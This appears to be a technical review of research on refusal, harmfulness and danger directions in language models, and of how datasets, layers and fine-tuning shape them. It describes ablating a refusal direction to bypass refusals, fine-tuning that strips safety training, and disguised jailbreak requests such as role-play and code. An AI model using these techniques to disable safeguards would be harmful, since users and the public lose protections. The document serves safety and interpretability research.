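A high score means that adding the vector makes harmless prompts look like harmful ones inside the model, and that removing it makes harmful prompts look like harmless ones. At a candidate's own layer and token, the first cosine would be close to 1 for every candidate, because adding μ − ν to ν gives μ. Good and bad candidates therefore differ in how the change carries through to other layers. Like Arditi and colleagues, the team excludes late layers and candidates that disturb the model's behavior on harmless prompts too much.

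This is particularly useful for models that have lost some of their safety training. If a fine-tuned model already answers most harmful requests, its refusal metric on harmful prompts is low, so removing even an irrelevant vector gives a good bypass score. The score is then no help in choosing between candidates. The induce score fails in the opposite case, when a model refuses everything. Siu and colleagues report that their method finds usable directions in both kinds of model, and that it steers ordinary chat models about as well as earlier methods.

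However, the method relies more heavily on the dataset labels. It favours any vector that makes harmful prompts resemble harmless ones, and some of that resemblance may be in topic or wording. A direction chosen this way needs the behavioural check as much as any other.

Siu and colleagues also point out that harmless prompts may have some activation along the refusal direction. The natural baseline for a projection is therefore the harmless average. In the earlier example, that average is 0.32, so a projection of zero would be lower than usual for a harmless prompt.

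### Contrasting refused requests with answered ones

Another way to reduce the influence of topic and wording is to put harmful requests on both sides of the subtraction. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, sort harmful prompts by what the unmodified model did with them, and compute for each layer

r⁽ˡ⁾ = μ⁽ˡ⁾(harmful and refused) − μ⁽ˡ⁾(harmful and answered)

at the last template token. If the two groups cover similar subjects in similar language, the effects of harm, topic and wording appear in both averages and largely cancel. What remains should have more to do with refusing.

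The difficulty is finding enough harmful requests that a well-trained model will answer. Llama 3 8B gave a standard refusal to 95 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. If individual activations vary by s around their group's average, the squared error of a difference in means is roughly

s² (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The variance of the difference between the two group means is 0.016s² with 128 prompts in each group, where s² is the variance within each group. With 128 refused requests and five answered, it is 0.21s², so the typical error is 3.6 times as large. The few answered requests are also likely to be unusual. If they are milder or more ambiguous than the refused ones, the subtraction would leave in some of the harmfulness it was meant to cancel.

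Fine-tuning that weakens refusal would provide more answered requests. But sorting the prompts again by whether the fine-tuned model answers them would change which prompts are in each group, making the new direction hard to compare with the old one. Any filter based on the model's behaviour has the same problem.

Kwon and colleagues average the cosine between a prompt's activation and the refusal vector across all layers, so they don't have to choose one. They treat a positive average as a sign that the model leans towards refusing. In one comparison, this signal separated harmful requests from mathematics problems more consistently than two alternatives. But for that comparison they describe building the signal from MaliciousInstruct and Alpaca, the usual contrast between harmful and harmless datasets, so the result is weak evidence for building it from refused and answered requests.

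The cut-off at zero also needs testing in each model. In the two-number example, the harmless prompt at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.45 with r, so it would count as leaning towards refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model might represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In a well-trained chat model, though, recognizing harm and refusing nearly always occur together, so a direction built from harmful and harmless prompts could track either one.

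Arditi and colleagues compared the refusal directions of four chat models with activations in the corresponding pre-trained models, which hardly ever refuse. Cosine similarity was high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The direction must therefore represent something before a model learns to refuse, and recognition of harm is an obvious possibility.

Reblitz-Richardson got a less clear result by computing a separate direction in the pre-trained version of OLMo 3 and comparing it with the chat model's. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.155, while the upper end of the range expected by chance was 0.07. Both findings could be true, because a pre-trained model might respond to harm mainly along another direction and only weakly along the one that later controls refusal. The studies also used different models.

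Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template that follows it. The model has seen the full request by both points. The team had noticed that chat models refuse much less when the template tokens are missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

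One study first located two groups of activations at each token, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. It then examined which group the activations resembled when the model made a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one.

| Mistake | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
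| Harmful request that the model answered | Closer to harmful requests that it refused | Closer to harmless requests that it answered |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Closer to harmless requests that it answered | Closer to harmful requests that it refused |

Activations at the instruction token clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the template token clustered by how the model responded. Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average instruction-token activations for harmful and harmless requests. They report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

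Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so this effect doesn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. Recognizing danger would then produce "Certainly", while the usual language of refusal would produce "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

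The team concludes that the harmfulness direction alters the model's judgement and that the refusal direction mostly does not. The first claim is more convincing, because "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal sounds. The second is harder to interpret, because their slides show that adding the refusal direction changes the answer for a harmful request from the normal "Certainly" to "No", apparently by favouring negative words.

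A reader of Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. The team replied that "refusal direction" names the vector by its function, and that the vector may work by drawing out words that express refusal, depending on the context.

Evidence from other models is mixed. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5 14B and 23% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. But the direction flipped none of Llama's answers in a stricter version of the test that compared it with random vectors of the same length.

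Another weakness of reading harmfulness at the last instruction token is that this token differs from prompt to prompt. It might be a full stop, a question mark or an ordinary word, whereas the template tokens are always the same. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harmfulness direction in 75 separately pre-trained models and found that the token ending the instruction explained the projections in 71 of them, so the study stopped using the direction as a comparison.

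The common datasets are prone to this problem. Arditi and colleagues print a sample of five harmful and five harmless training prompts, and one of the harmful prompts ends in a punctuation mark, compared with three of the harmless ones. Choosing prompts with matching endings would help, as would subtracting the average projection for each ending. When *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* subtracted these averages, models trained on the same recipe agreed about as well on harmfulness (average correlation 0.74) as on refusal (0.73 to 0.80). This suggests that the harmfulness direction contains a real signal as well as the punctuation.

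### How far apart the two directions are

GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between the model's harmfulness and refusal directions, an angle of about 81 degrees. The harmfulness direction came from activations at the instruction token for pairs of similarly worded harmful and harmless requests. It separated the two kinds of request well, with averages about five standard deviations apart. The refusal direction came from activations later in the prompt, for requests that the model refused and requests that it answered.

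When Reblitz-Richardson measured both directions at the instruction token, their cosine rose from 0.16 to 0.977. Close agreement at the same token is unsurprising, since the prompts used to build the directions overlapped. The low value depends a good deal on where in the prompt the directions are measured, so it would be wrong to treat them as two fixed, separate directions present throughout the model.

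Cosines between directions at the template tokens also need a different standard of comparison. The chance level of about 0.016 assumes that activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. One can estimate how many dimensions they really use with the participation ratio,

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal axis. The ratio is 4,096 if the variance is spread evenly over all the axes and 1 if it lies entirely along one. At the template token just before the answer, Reblitz-Richardson measured between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models.

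With about 15 effective dimensions, unrelated directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√15, or 0.26. In Reblitz-Richardson's simulations, only 5% of unrelated pairs had a cosine above 0.41 for OLMo 3, 0.42 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B. Chance could therefore explain a cosine of 0.4 between refusal directions from before and after fine-tuning, even though it might look like strong agreement.

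The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues computed both directions from the same AdvBench and UltraChat prompts, using the two tokens that Zhao and colleagues chose. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between the directions peaked around layer 12 and was lowest between layers 20 and 28.

Layer 12 is also where Arditi and colleagues found the best refusal direction in the closely related Llama 3 8B. They used a different template token, so the match is only suggestive. But the vector that controls refusal most effectively may come from a part of the model where refusal and harmfulness are hardest to separate. If so, a change in the projection onto that vector could reflect a change in either one.

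Using the harmfulness and refusal directions together, researchers can distinguish failures that look the same in the model's output. Chua and colleagues examined disguised harmful requests that got harmful answers. At layer 27, requests framed as role-play had high harmfulness projections but low refusal projections, while requests hidden in computer code were low on both. The model seems to have represented the role-play requests as harmful, but not the requests hidden in code.

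The team also measured the two directions in the model's answers, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. For the refusal direction, they compared refusals with harmful answers to the same prompts, so the prompts did not differ. Even when the harmfulness projection was low on a disguised request, it often rose once the model began to write the harmful answer, which a measurement of the prompt alone would miss.

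HARC, the fine-tuning method that Chua and colleagues built on these findings, trains a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the method minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

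where m is a target value. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which discourages activation along either direction. HARC applies the same penalties to the model's answers, trains the model on explicit refusals, and adds a KL term that keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original.

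After HARC training, the average attack success rate across four kinds of disguised request fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5 7B, and both models refused fewer harmless requests. Because HARC includes ordinary refusal training, we cannot tell from these results alone how much of the improvement came from linking the two directions. The cosine similarity between the directions rose sharply in the layers HARC targeted.

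During training, directions computed from the original model gradually stopped matching the new activations. Chua and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing them at regular intervals and blending each new version with the old one:

v_new = normalise( (1 − β) v_old + β v_fresh )

where β sets the weight of the fresh estimate and normalising restores the length to 1. A direction computed once, before fine-tuning, gets no such correction.

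## From unsafe examples to a danger direction in weight space

A danger direction, unlike a refusal direction, requires training the model. Wang and colleagues built one danger direction from Aegis and another from BeaverTails, along with a safety direction for comparison.

### Task vectors

The method comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, who fine-tuned models on particular tasks and subtracted the starting weights from the final ones:

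τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

The task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. Adding λτ to the starting weights gives the original model when λ is 0 and the fine-tuned model when λ is 1. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way and usually makes the model worse at the task.

In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original weights lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the size of the change alone could not explain the drop.

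Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied this arithmetic to safety. Adding a safety vector cut the rate of harmful answers from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models, and from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with methods that train few parameters. *LSSF* (2026) and *EnchTable* (2025) obtain similar vectors by training a model on harmful requests with compliant answers, then reversing the sign of the resulting weight change. According to *LSSF*, this is more practical because undoing a model's safety training takes much less data than creating it. Wang and colleagues keep the original sign because they want to measure movement towards the unsafe state.

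### Building the two directions

Starting from a chat model with weights θ₀, Wang and colleagues compute

V_danger = θ_harmful − θ₀

V_safety = θ_aligned − θ₀

θ_harmful is the set of weights after supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 unsafe examples from either Aegis or BeaverTails, and θ_aligned is the set after DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. All runs use LoRA at rank 8, and each matrix contributes its drift, 2BA, to the direction. If LoRA covers all the attention and MLP matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, it trains about 21 million parameters, and the direction has about 7 billion entries.

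Training makes ten passes through the data in batches of eight, which comes to 3,750 updates for a danger direction and about 12,500 for a safety direction. The danger directions use the final weights, while the safety direction uses an intermediate checkpoint that did well in preliminary safety tests. An appendix to the paper puts this checkpoint at update 9,000 for Qwen3-8B and 7,000 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but later tables give these two numbers the other way round.

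Subtracting θ₀ removes what the model had already learned but keeps everything it learned from the new examples, whether or not it relates to harm. This differs from subtracting the harmless average in a refusal direction, because the danger direction has no contrast set. DPO partly provides one for the safety direction, since it compares two answers to the same prompt and features that both answers share tend to cancel.

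The safety direction also can't be assumed to be the danger direction in reverse. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared a similar pair of directions in Llama-2-7B. Its alignment direction is the chat model's weights minus the pre-trained model's, which takes no further training to compute. The cosine similarity between this direction and the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.0006, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Safety fell quickly along the harmful direction but held up over a much longer range along the alignment direction. The alignment direction includes everything the developer taught the model after pre-training, so it is broader than a safety direction from DPO. Still, the result suggests that a model can become less safe without reversing its safety training.

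### The steering check

To check their directions, Wang and colleagues moved the weights to

θ(α) = θ₀ + αV

for a range of values of α, which here is a step size and has nothing to do with LoRA's scaling factor. At each step, the model answered harmful questions from a set that Bhardwaj and colleagues compiled, with 550 questions in 11 categories, and a reward model gave the answers a Safety Score.

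Moving along either danger direction consistently lowered the score in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Moving along the safety direction raised it in the first two models, but in Llama-2-7B-Chat the effect was predictable only up to about α = 0.6. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high starting score, above 6.0, which their DPO training failed to improve. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves the meaning of this model's safety direction unclear. If the training did not make the model safer, much of the weight change must reflect something other than safety.

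Part of the result for the danger directions was almost guaranteed, because the steered model at α = 1 is the model after unsafe training, which should give more unsafe answers. The check is informative mainly because the test questions come from a different dataset and because safety declines consistently as α increases toward 1, rather than only near 1.

The check would be more convincing if it included a random vector as a control, as Ilharco and colleagues did, because large enough changes in any direction can destroy safety. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. Small changes left the models safe, but safety collapsed abruptly beyond a certain distance. They call the safe region around the original weights a safety basin. The models broke down completely once the change exceeded about half the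 size of the weights.

LoRA usually changes the weights by far less than that, so a random vector as long as V_danger would probably do little harm. Wang and colleagues do not report trying one, or testing whether steering also damaged unrelated abilities. One random vector might not be enough for a comparison. Peng and colleagues found that averaging over three random directions gave nearly the same result as averaging over eight, while *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses 100 to measure the basin.

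The check also covers only a straight line through θ₀, and fine-tuning can move the weights off that line. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tracked the main directions of improvement on a task while training a very small transformer. After 100 updates, the overlap between the current and original directions had fallen from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17. If safety behaves similarly in large models, a direction that passes the check at θ₀ may be less relevant as fine-tuning proceeds.

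### What else the training writes into the weights

Supervised fine-tuning on unsafe examples trains a model to comply, but it also makes the examples' typical length, tone and layout more probable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), a separate team, use this effect deliberately in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. They train models on contrasting writing styles, subtract their weights, and use the difference to control another model's style.

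Answer length also affects training, because the loss is averaged over the tokens in each answer. Wang and colleagues found that the first token and the end marker of short answers have unusually high losses, and a short answer has few other tokens to lower the average. In Dolly, the 1,000 shortest answers (four to nine tokens) had losses between 2 and 12, compared with mostly 1 to 4 for the 1,000 longest. Higher losses generally produce larger gradients, so short answers change the weights more. Two sets of 3,000 unsafe examples could therefore give different danger directions partly because their answers differ in length.

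The steering check cannot rule this out because it moves the weights along the whole direction at once. Suppose a model had only two weights, with harmful compliance depending on the first and answer style on the second, and unsafe training changed them by (3, 4). Moving the weights along this vector would make the model less safe, so the vector would pass the check. But a harmless fine-tuning run that changed only style, by (0, 4), would have a projection of 3.2 and look more dangerous than a run that changed only compliance, by (3, 0), which would have a projection of 1.8.

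Even benign data might produce a "danger direction" that passes this check. Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca also lowers the Safety Score, so the score would fall as α goes from 0 to 1 along the resulting weight change, though perhaps less steadily. The check shows that a direction leads to less safe behaviour, but not that it is specific to unsafe training.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give reason to take this seriously. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models separately on 4,000 unsafe BeaverTails examples and on 20,000 mathematics problems. For each weight matrix, they found the main directions of change and calculated

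overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are unit vectors along the k₁ and k₂ main directions of the two changes, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two are at right angles. All the pairs they compared overlapped more than chance would predict. The harmful and mathematical changes overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed alignment change, which leads back towards the pre-trained model. The team concludes that no separate region of weight space holds safety.

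This is a serious objection to treating every movement along V_danger as dangerous. However, two weight changes can share most of their main directions and still differ along an important one. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in largely overlapping regions. Even so, a single direction can control refusal in many models.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) looked for a safety-related difference between weight changes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compared two fine-tuning runs on 100 benign examples each, one using a method that weakens safety and the other a matched benign run. The two weight changes had a cosine of 0.62 over all the entries in one type of attention matrix. Over the 5% of entries where they differed most, the cosine was −0.06, partly because those entries were chosen for differing. Stronger evidence is that, on those entries,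 the safety-weakening change was closer than the benign one to two examples of harmful fine-tuning (cosines of 0.13 against 0.04, and 0.23 against 0.20). The second gap is small, but both gaps suggest that shared effects of fine-tuning can hide a difference related to safety.

Such comparisons require every LoRA run to start from the same random matrix A, as the runs in *Safety Offset Learning* did. Because B starts at zero, the first update changes a weight matrix by (α/r) ΔB A₀, where α is LoRA's scaling factor. Every row of that change is a linear combination of the r rows of A₀. With rank 8 and 4,096 columns, the first updates from two runs on identical data but with different random matrices would have an expected cosine of only about 8/4,096, or 0.002. Later training of A can change this, but a low cosine between two danger directions might still result from different random starting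 points rather than different datasets.

A matched control would deal with the unwanted content more directly. Researchers could train another copy of the model on safe answers to the same requests, with similar length and layout, and compute

V_contrast = θ_harmful − θ_matched

This would give the danger direction the contrast set it lacks. Another approach is to change the training. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) found that task arithmetic in vision-language models depends on how well the weights separate different tasks, and that training a linear approximation of the model improves this separation. *EnchTable* uses a related constraint to get a purer safety vector.

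### Weight directions and activation directions

The table compares the two kinds of direction, using Arditi and colleagues' procedure for the refusal direction and Wang and colleagues' for the danger direction.

| | Refusal direction | Danger direction |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Harmful and harmless prompts | Harmful prompts with unsafe answers |
| Computation | 256 prompts, plus up to about 15,000 further runs to choose a vector in Llama 3 8B | 30,000 training passes, each forward and backward |
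| Entries, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama | 4,096 | About 7 billion |
| What researchers project onto it | An activation at a chosen layer and token | A change in weights |
| Needed for a measurement | Prompts to run through the model | The starting weights and a model of the same architecture |
| What it can describe | The response to a single prompt | A training run, or the update from one training example |

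Another drawback of building a danger direction is that it creates a model trained to answer harmful requests, which the researchers then have to keep secure. But the direction lets them measure a fine-tuned model's safety without choosing test prompts. They can also estimate the effect of a training example before using it, which a refusal direction built from prompts does not allow by itself. The two kinds of direction can be used together. For example, *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) removes a harm direction from the weights, then adjusts the activations in a separate step.

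No cosine exists between a refusal direction and a danger direction, because the dot product requires vectors with the same number of entries in the same coordinates. To compare them, one has to translate the weight change into activations. The simplest way is to run the same prompts through the model before and after the change and average the difference:

u⁽ˡ⁾ = average over prompts t of [ x⁽ˡ⁾(t; θ₀ + V_danger) − x⁽ˡ⁾(t; θ₀) ]

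u and the refusal direction have the same number of entries when they are measured at the same layer and token, so their cosine is well defined. The cosine still depends on the prompts, because a weight change ΔW shifts the output for input x by ΔWx. For example, a weight change that adds the first entry of the input to the first entry of the output would shift the output for (2, 1) by (2, 0) but would not change the output for (0, 3). Adding a fixed vector to the activations would shift both outputs equally.

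*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to the weights of a transformer's MLP have similar effects to changes in its input. The exception is the last weight matrix, where a change adds a term that has no counterpart among the effects of changing the input and can only be accounted for by shifting the MLP's output.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found reasonable agreement between the two kinds of direction in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They took a single training step on a task with true and false statements and measured the average shift in activations. At the best layers, this shift had a cosine of 0.58 with the difference in means between true and false statements. The agreement collapsed when they made the learning rate ten times larger. A danger direction results from 3,750 updates, so running both versions of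 the model is more reliable than using a formula for small changes. A negative cosine between u and the refusal direction would then mean that unsafe training had, on average, pushed those prompts' activations away from refusal.

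## How the source dataset changes the refusal direction

Refusal directions computed from different harmful prompts can differ considerably, even for the same model, layer and token. Joad and colleagues computed eleven directions for each of three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B), and comparing them shows how large the differences can be.

Seven of the eleven sets concern safety or policy. WildGuardMix, XSTest and the safety part of CoCoNot supply one each, and the other four are the four groups of SORRY-Bench. The remaining four sets are CoCoNot's non-safety categories, such as incomplete requests. The paper labels the XSTest set "OverRefusal", but according to the appendix, the requests the model should decline are XSTest's unsafe prompts.

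### How far the directions differ

Directions from different datasets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, though the full range was much wider. Separate samples from the same dataset gave almost the same direction. The table shows six of the eleven directions in Gemma.

| | WildGuardMix | XSTest | CoCoNot, safety | SORRY-Bench, crime | CoCoNot, incomplete | CoCoNot, indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
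| WildGuardMix | 1 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| XSTest | 0.63 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.72 | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| CoCoNot, safety | 0.66 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SORRY-Bench, crime | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| CoCoNot, incomplete | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.69 |
| CoCoNot, indeterminate | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1 |

The refusal direction clearly depends on the reason for declining. Directions from two safety sets have an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.42 for directions from a safety set and one of the other four sets. The source dataset also seems to matter, because the direction from CoCoNot's safety requests is slightly closer to the one from CoCoNot's indeterminate questions (0.72) than to the one from WildGuardMix (0.66).

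A cosine of 0.5 is also weaker evidence of similarity here than it would usually be, because ten of the eleven directions share the same harmless prompts. Let L₁ and L₂ be the distances from the harmless average to the averages for two sets of declined requests, and let D be the distance between those two averages. Then

cosine = (L₁² + L₂² − D²) / (2 L₁ L₂)

Two directions can appear moderately similar even when their sets of requests are as far from each other as each is from the harmless prompts. In that case, the three averages form an equilateral triangle and the cosine between the directions is 0.5. XSTest has its own harmless prompts, and its direction has the lowest average cosine with the four non-safety directions, at 0.12.

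Researchers can easily mistake these differences for drift caused by fine-tuning. A researcher who computed Gemma's refusal direction from WildGuardMix before fine-tuning and from XSTest afterwards would find a cosine similarity of about 0.63 between the two, even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

### Adding and removing the directions

Joad and colleagues tested the effect of adding each direction, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the directions at the highest strength raised refusal rates to at least 98% for harmful prompts and at least 88% for harmless ones. Results were similar in the other two models, except for the direction from incomplete requests, which left both rates near 50% in Qwen.

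The team describes the directions as a single control knob. That fits the strongest setting, where nearly everything is refused, but the directions differ more at moderate strength. At strength 30 in Gemma, the safety directions produced 95–99% refusal of harmful prompts and 56–82% over-refusal. The other four produced 91–96% and 38–40%. (At strength 10, over-refusal was only 20–29%, well below the 50% that the design implies for the unmodified model, so it is safest to compare directions with each other at the same strength.)

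Overlap with the safety directions does not explain most of the over-refusal that the non-safety directions cause. Adding 100 units of the direction from incomplete requests gave 88% over-refusal. That direction has a cosine of 0.13 with the WildGuardMix direction, so the addition moves an activation only 13 units along the WildGuardMix direction. Adding 10 units of the WildGuardMix direction gave 25% over-refusal and adding 30 gave 59%, so the effect expected from 13 units is far below 88%.

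The choice of direction affected the reasons given for refusing, which a refusal rate does not measure. When the team added the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 of Gemma's sampled responses cited the model's own limitations. With the direction from incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals cited an unclear request, and with two of the SORRY-Bench directions, all refusals cited harm. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the most common reason under the direction from requests that treat the model as a person was safety, at 48%.

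Removing a direction is a harder test because it has a large effect only if the direction contains most of what the model relies on to refuse. The team removed one direction at a time and tested each model on requests it normally refused, pooled from all eleven sets. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the model stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
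|---|---|---|---|
| From one set, average of the eleven | 21 | 23 | 2 |
| From one set, highest of the eleven | 92 | 40 | 14 |
| From all eleven sets mixed, average of five samples | 35 | 38 | 46 |

On average, a mixed direction accounted for more refusals than a direction from one set, and in Gemma the gap was very large. But in Llama and Qwen, the best single-set direction did better than the average mixture. The five mixed samples in Qwen ranged from 17% to 64%.

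The paper's main table lists much higher figures for the mixed direction, at 87% in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. In the appendix's detailed results, however, these numbers belong to other directions. The one behind Qwen's 87% came from WildGuardMix alone, so a single dataset can also produce a direction with a broad effect. Among the original eleven directions, the one from WildGuardMix accounted for only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, so the selection of prompts within a dataset may matter as much as the choice of dataset. This possibility is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect agreement between random samples, although the team measured that agreement in Gemma, not Qwen.

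### A shared core

To find out why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it "fires" when it contributes to the sum. For each set of prompts, the team ranked latents by

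Δ = (share of refused harmful prompts on which the latent fires) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires)

The autoencoder for Gemma's layer 20 has 16,384 latents. The team listed the 1,000 latents with the highest Δ for each of the eleven sets, and 893 latents appeared on every list. They conclude that the refusal directions share a core group of latents and also use smaller groups specific to a subject or style of refusal.

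A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose that one latent belongs to the core and that each of two directions also has a latent of its own:

a = (3, 4, 0) and b = (3, 0, 4)

Both vectors have length 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.36. Adding either one at strength 100 moves the core by 60 units, so both would promote refusal. But removing b's component along a leaves (1.92, −1.44, 4), which has 64% of b's core and 93% of its length. Directions like these would have nearly the same effect when added, but removing one would leave much of the other intact, as in the experiments.

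The overlap between the lists may overstate the size of the core. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that about 91 latents fire at a time in an autoencoder of the same size at the same layer of Gemma. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many latents that hardly ever fired on the prompts. Their scores would be tied near zero, and if the ranking broke those ties the same way each time, the lists would look more alike.

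The steering results avoid this problem because they use only the top ten latents for each set. Adding the average direction of those ten raised both refusal and over-refusal in Gemma, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. The top-ranked latents also reproduced the original refusal directions fairly well, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

The latents in the core do not have fixed meanings either. A language model labelled one of them a detector of harmful public messages when given the prompts from all the datasets, but a detector of unsupported formats when given only CoCoNot's requests that exceed a model's abilities.

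### Topic or reason for refusing

The eleven sets cover different subjects, so their directions could reflect what the requests are about rather than why the model should decline them. Joad and colleagues had a language model label each request's topic without seeing which set it came from, and grouped the labels into 18 domains. No domain accounted for more than 12% of the requests. Politics and law appeared in all eleven sets, and technology and health in ten each. Topic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the directions, but the sets contain these topics in different proportions, which can affect a direction computed by averaging over requests.

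In a second experiment, a language model rewrote the 32 requests used to build a direction, keeping their topic but changing the likely reason for refusing them. The team rebuilt the direction from the rewritten requests, added it to Gemma and counted how many responses to 50 harmful prompts gave the new reason for refusing.

| Rewriting | Reason counted | Unmodified model | With the rebuilt direction |
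|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to capability | The model's abilities or nature | 6 | 26 |
| Safety to missing information | Request unclear | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported format | The model's abilities or nature | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | Harm | 26 | 33 |
| Capability to safety | Harm | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format to safety | Harm | 26 | 30 |

The first row is good evidence that a direction can change while its topic stays the same. The last three changes are small, and two of the rewritings had no effect. The team suggests that once a model recognises a request as harmful, it will refuse on safety grounds however the request is phrased. Comparing each set with its original direction would have been more informative than comparing it with the unmodified model, because it would isolate the effect of the rewriting. The experiment also can't separate the reason for refusing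 from the wording, because the rewritten requests use different words.

### Different tasks and different kinds of refusal

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, arguing that refusals of harmful requests share one direction across tasks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless, sensitive and harmful text within five tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and rephrasing. A single direction at layer 11 separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones almost completely, and removing it reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

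The two studies mostly compare different things. Maskey and colleagues varied the task around the harmful content, whereas Joad and colleagues varied the reason for declining, and only seven of their eleven sets concern safety. The directions from those seven sets resemble each other much more than they resemble the other four, which is compatible with a large shared component. But the directions from two safety sets can have a cosine as low as 0.39, so the studies still partly disagree. The removal test does not resolve this disagreement, because one vector could account for most refusals even if each task would give a different direction by itself.

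The studies agree more closely about over-refusal. Maskey and colleagues built a second direction by subtracting the average for answered harmless requests from the average for wrongly refused ones. Its cosine with the harmful-refusal direction reached only 0.41 at layer 17, and it varied by task. For example, wrongly refused translation requests were closer to other translation requests than to refused harmful ones.

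Joad and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gemma and found an average cosine of about 0.10 on a large pool of prompts and 0.39 when they used XSTest for the harmful-refusal direction. The value depends on the data and the model, but refusing a harmless request does not look like a weaker version of refusing a harmful one. A projection onto a standard refusal direction may therefore be a poor measure of whether fine-tuning has changed over-refusal.

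Khindkar and Povarova compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of "self-reference" questions, such as requests for the model's hidden instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. The closest category in Joad and colleagues' scheme is probably requests that treat the model as a person, and the direction for that category has a cosine similarity of 0.23 with the WildGuardMix direction.

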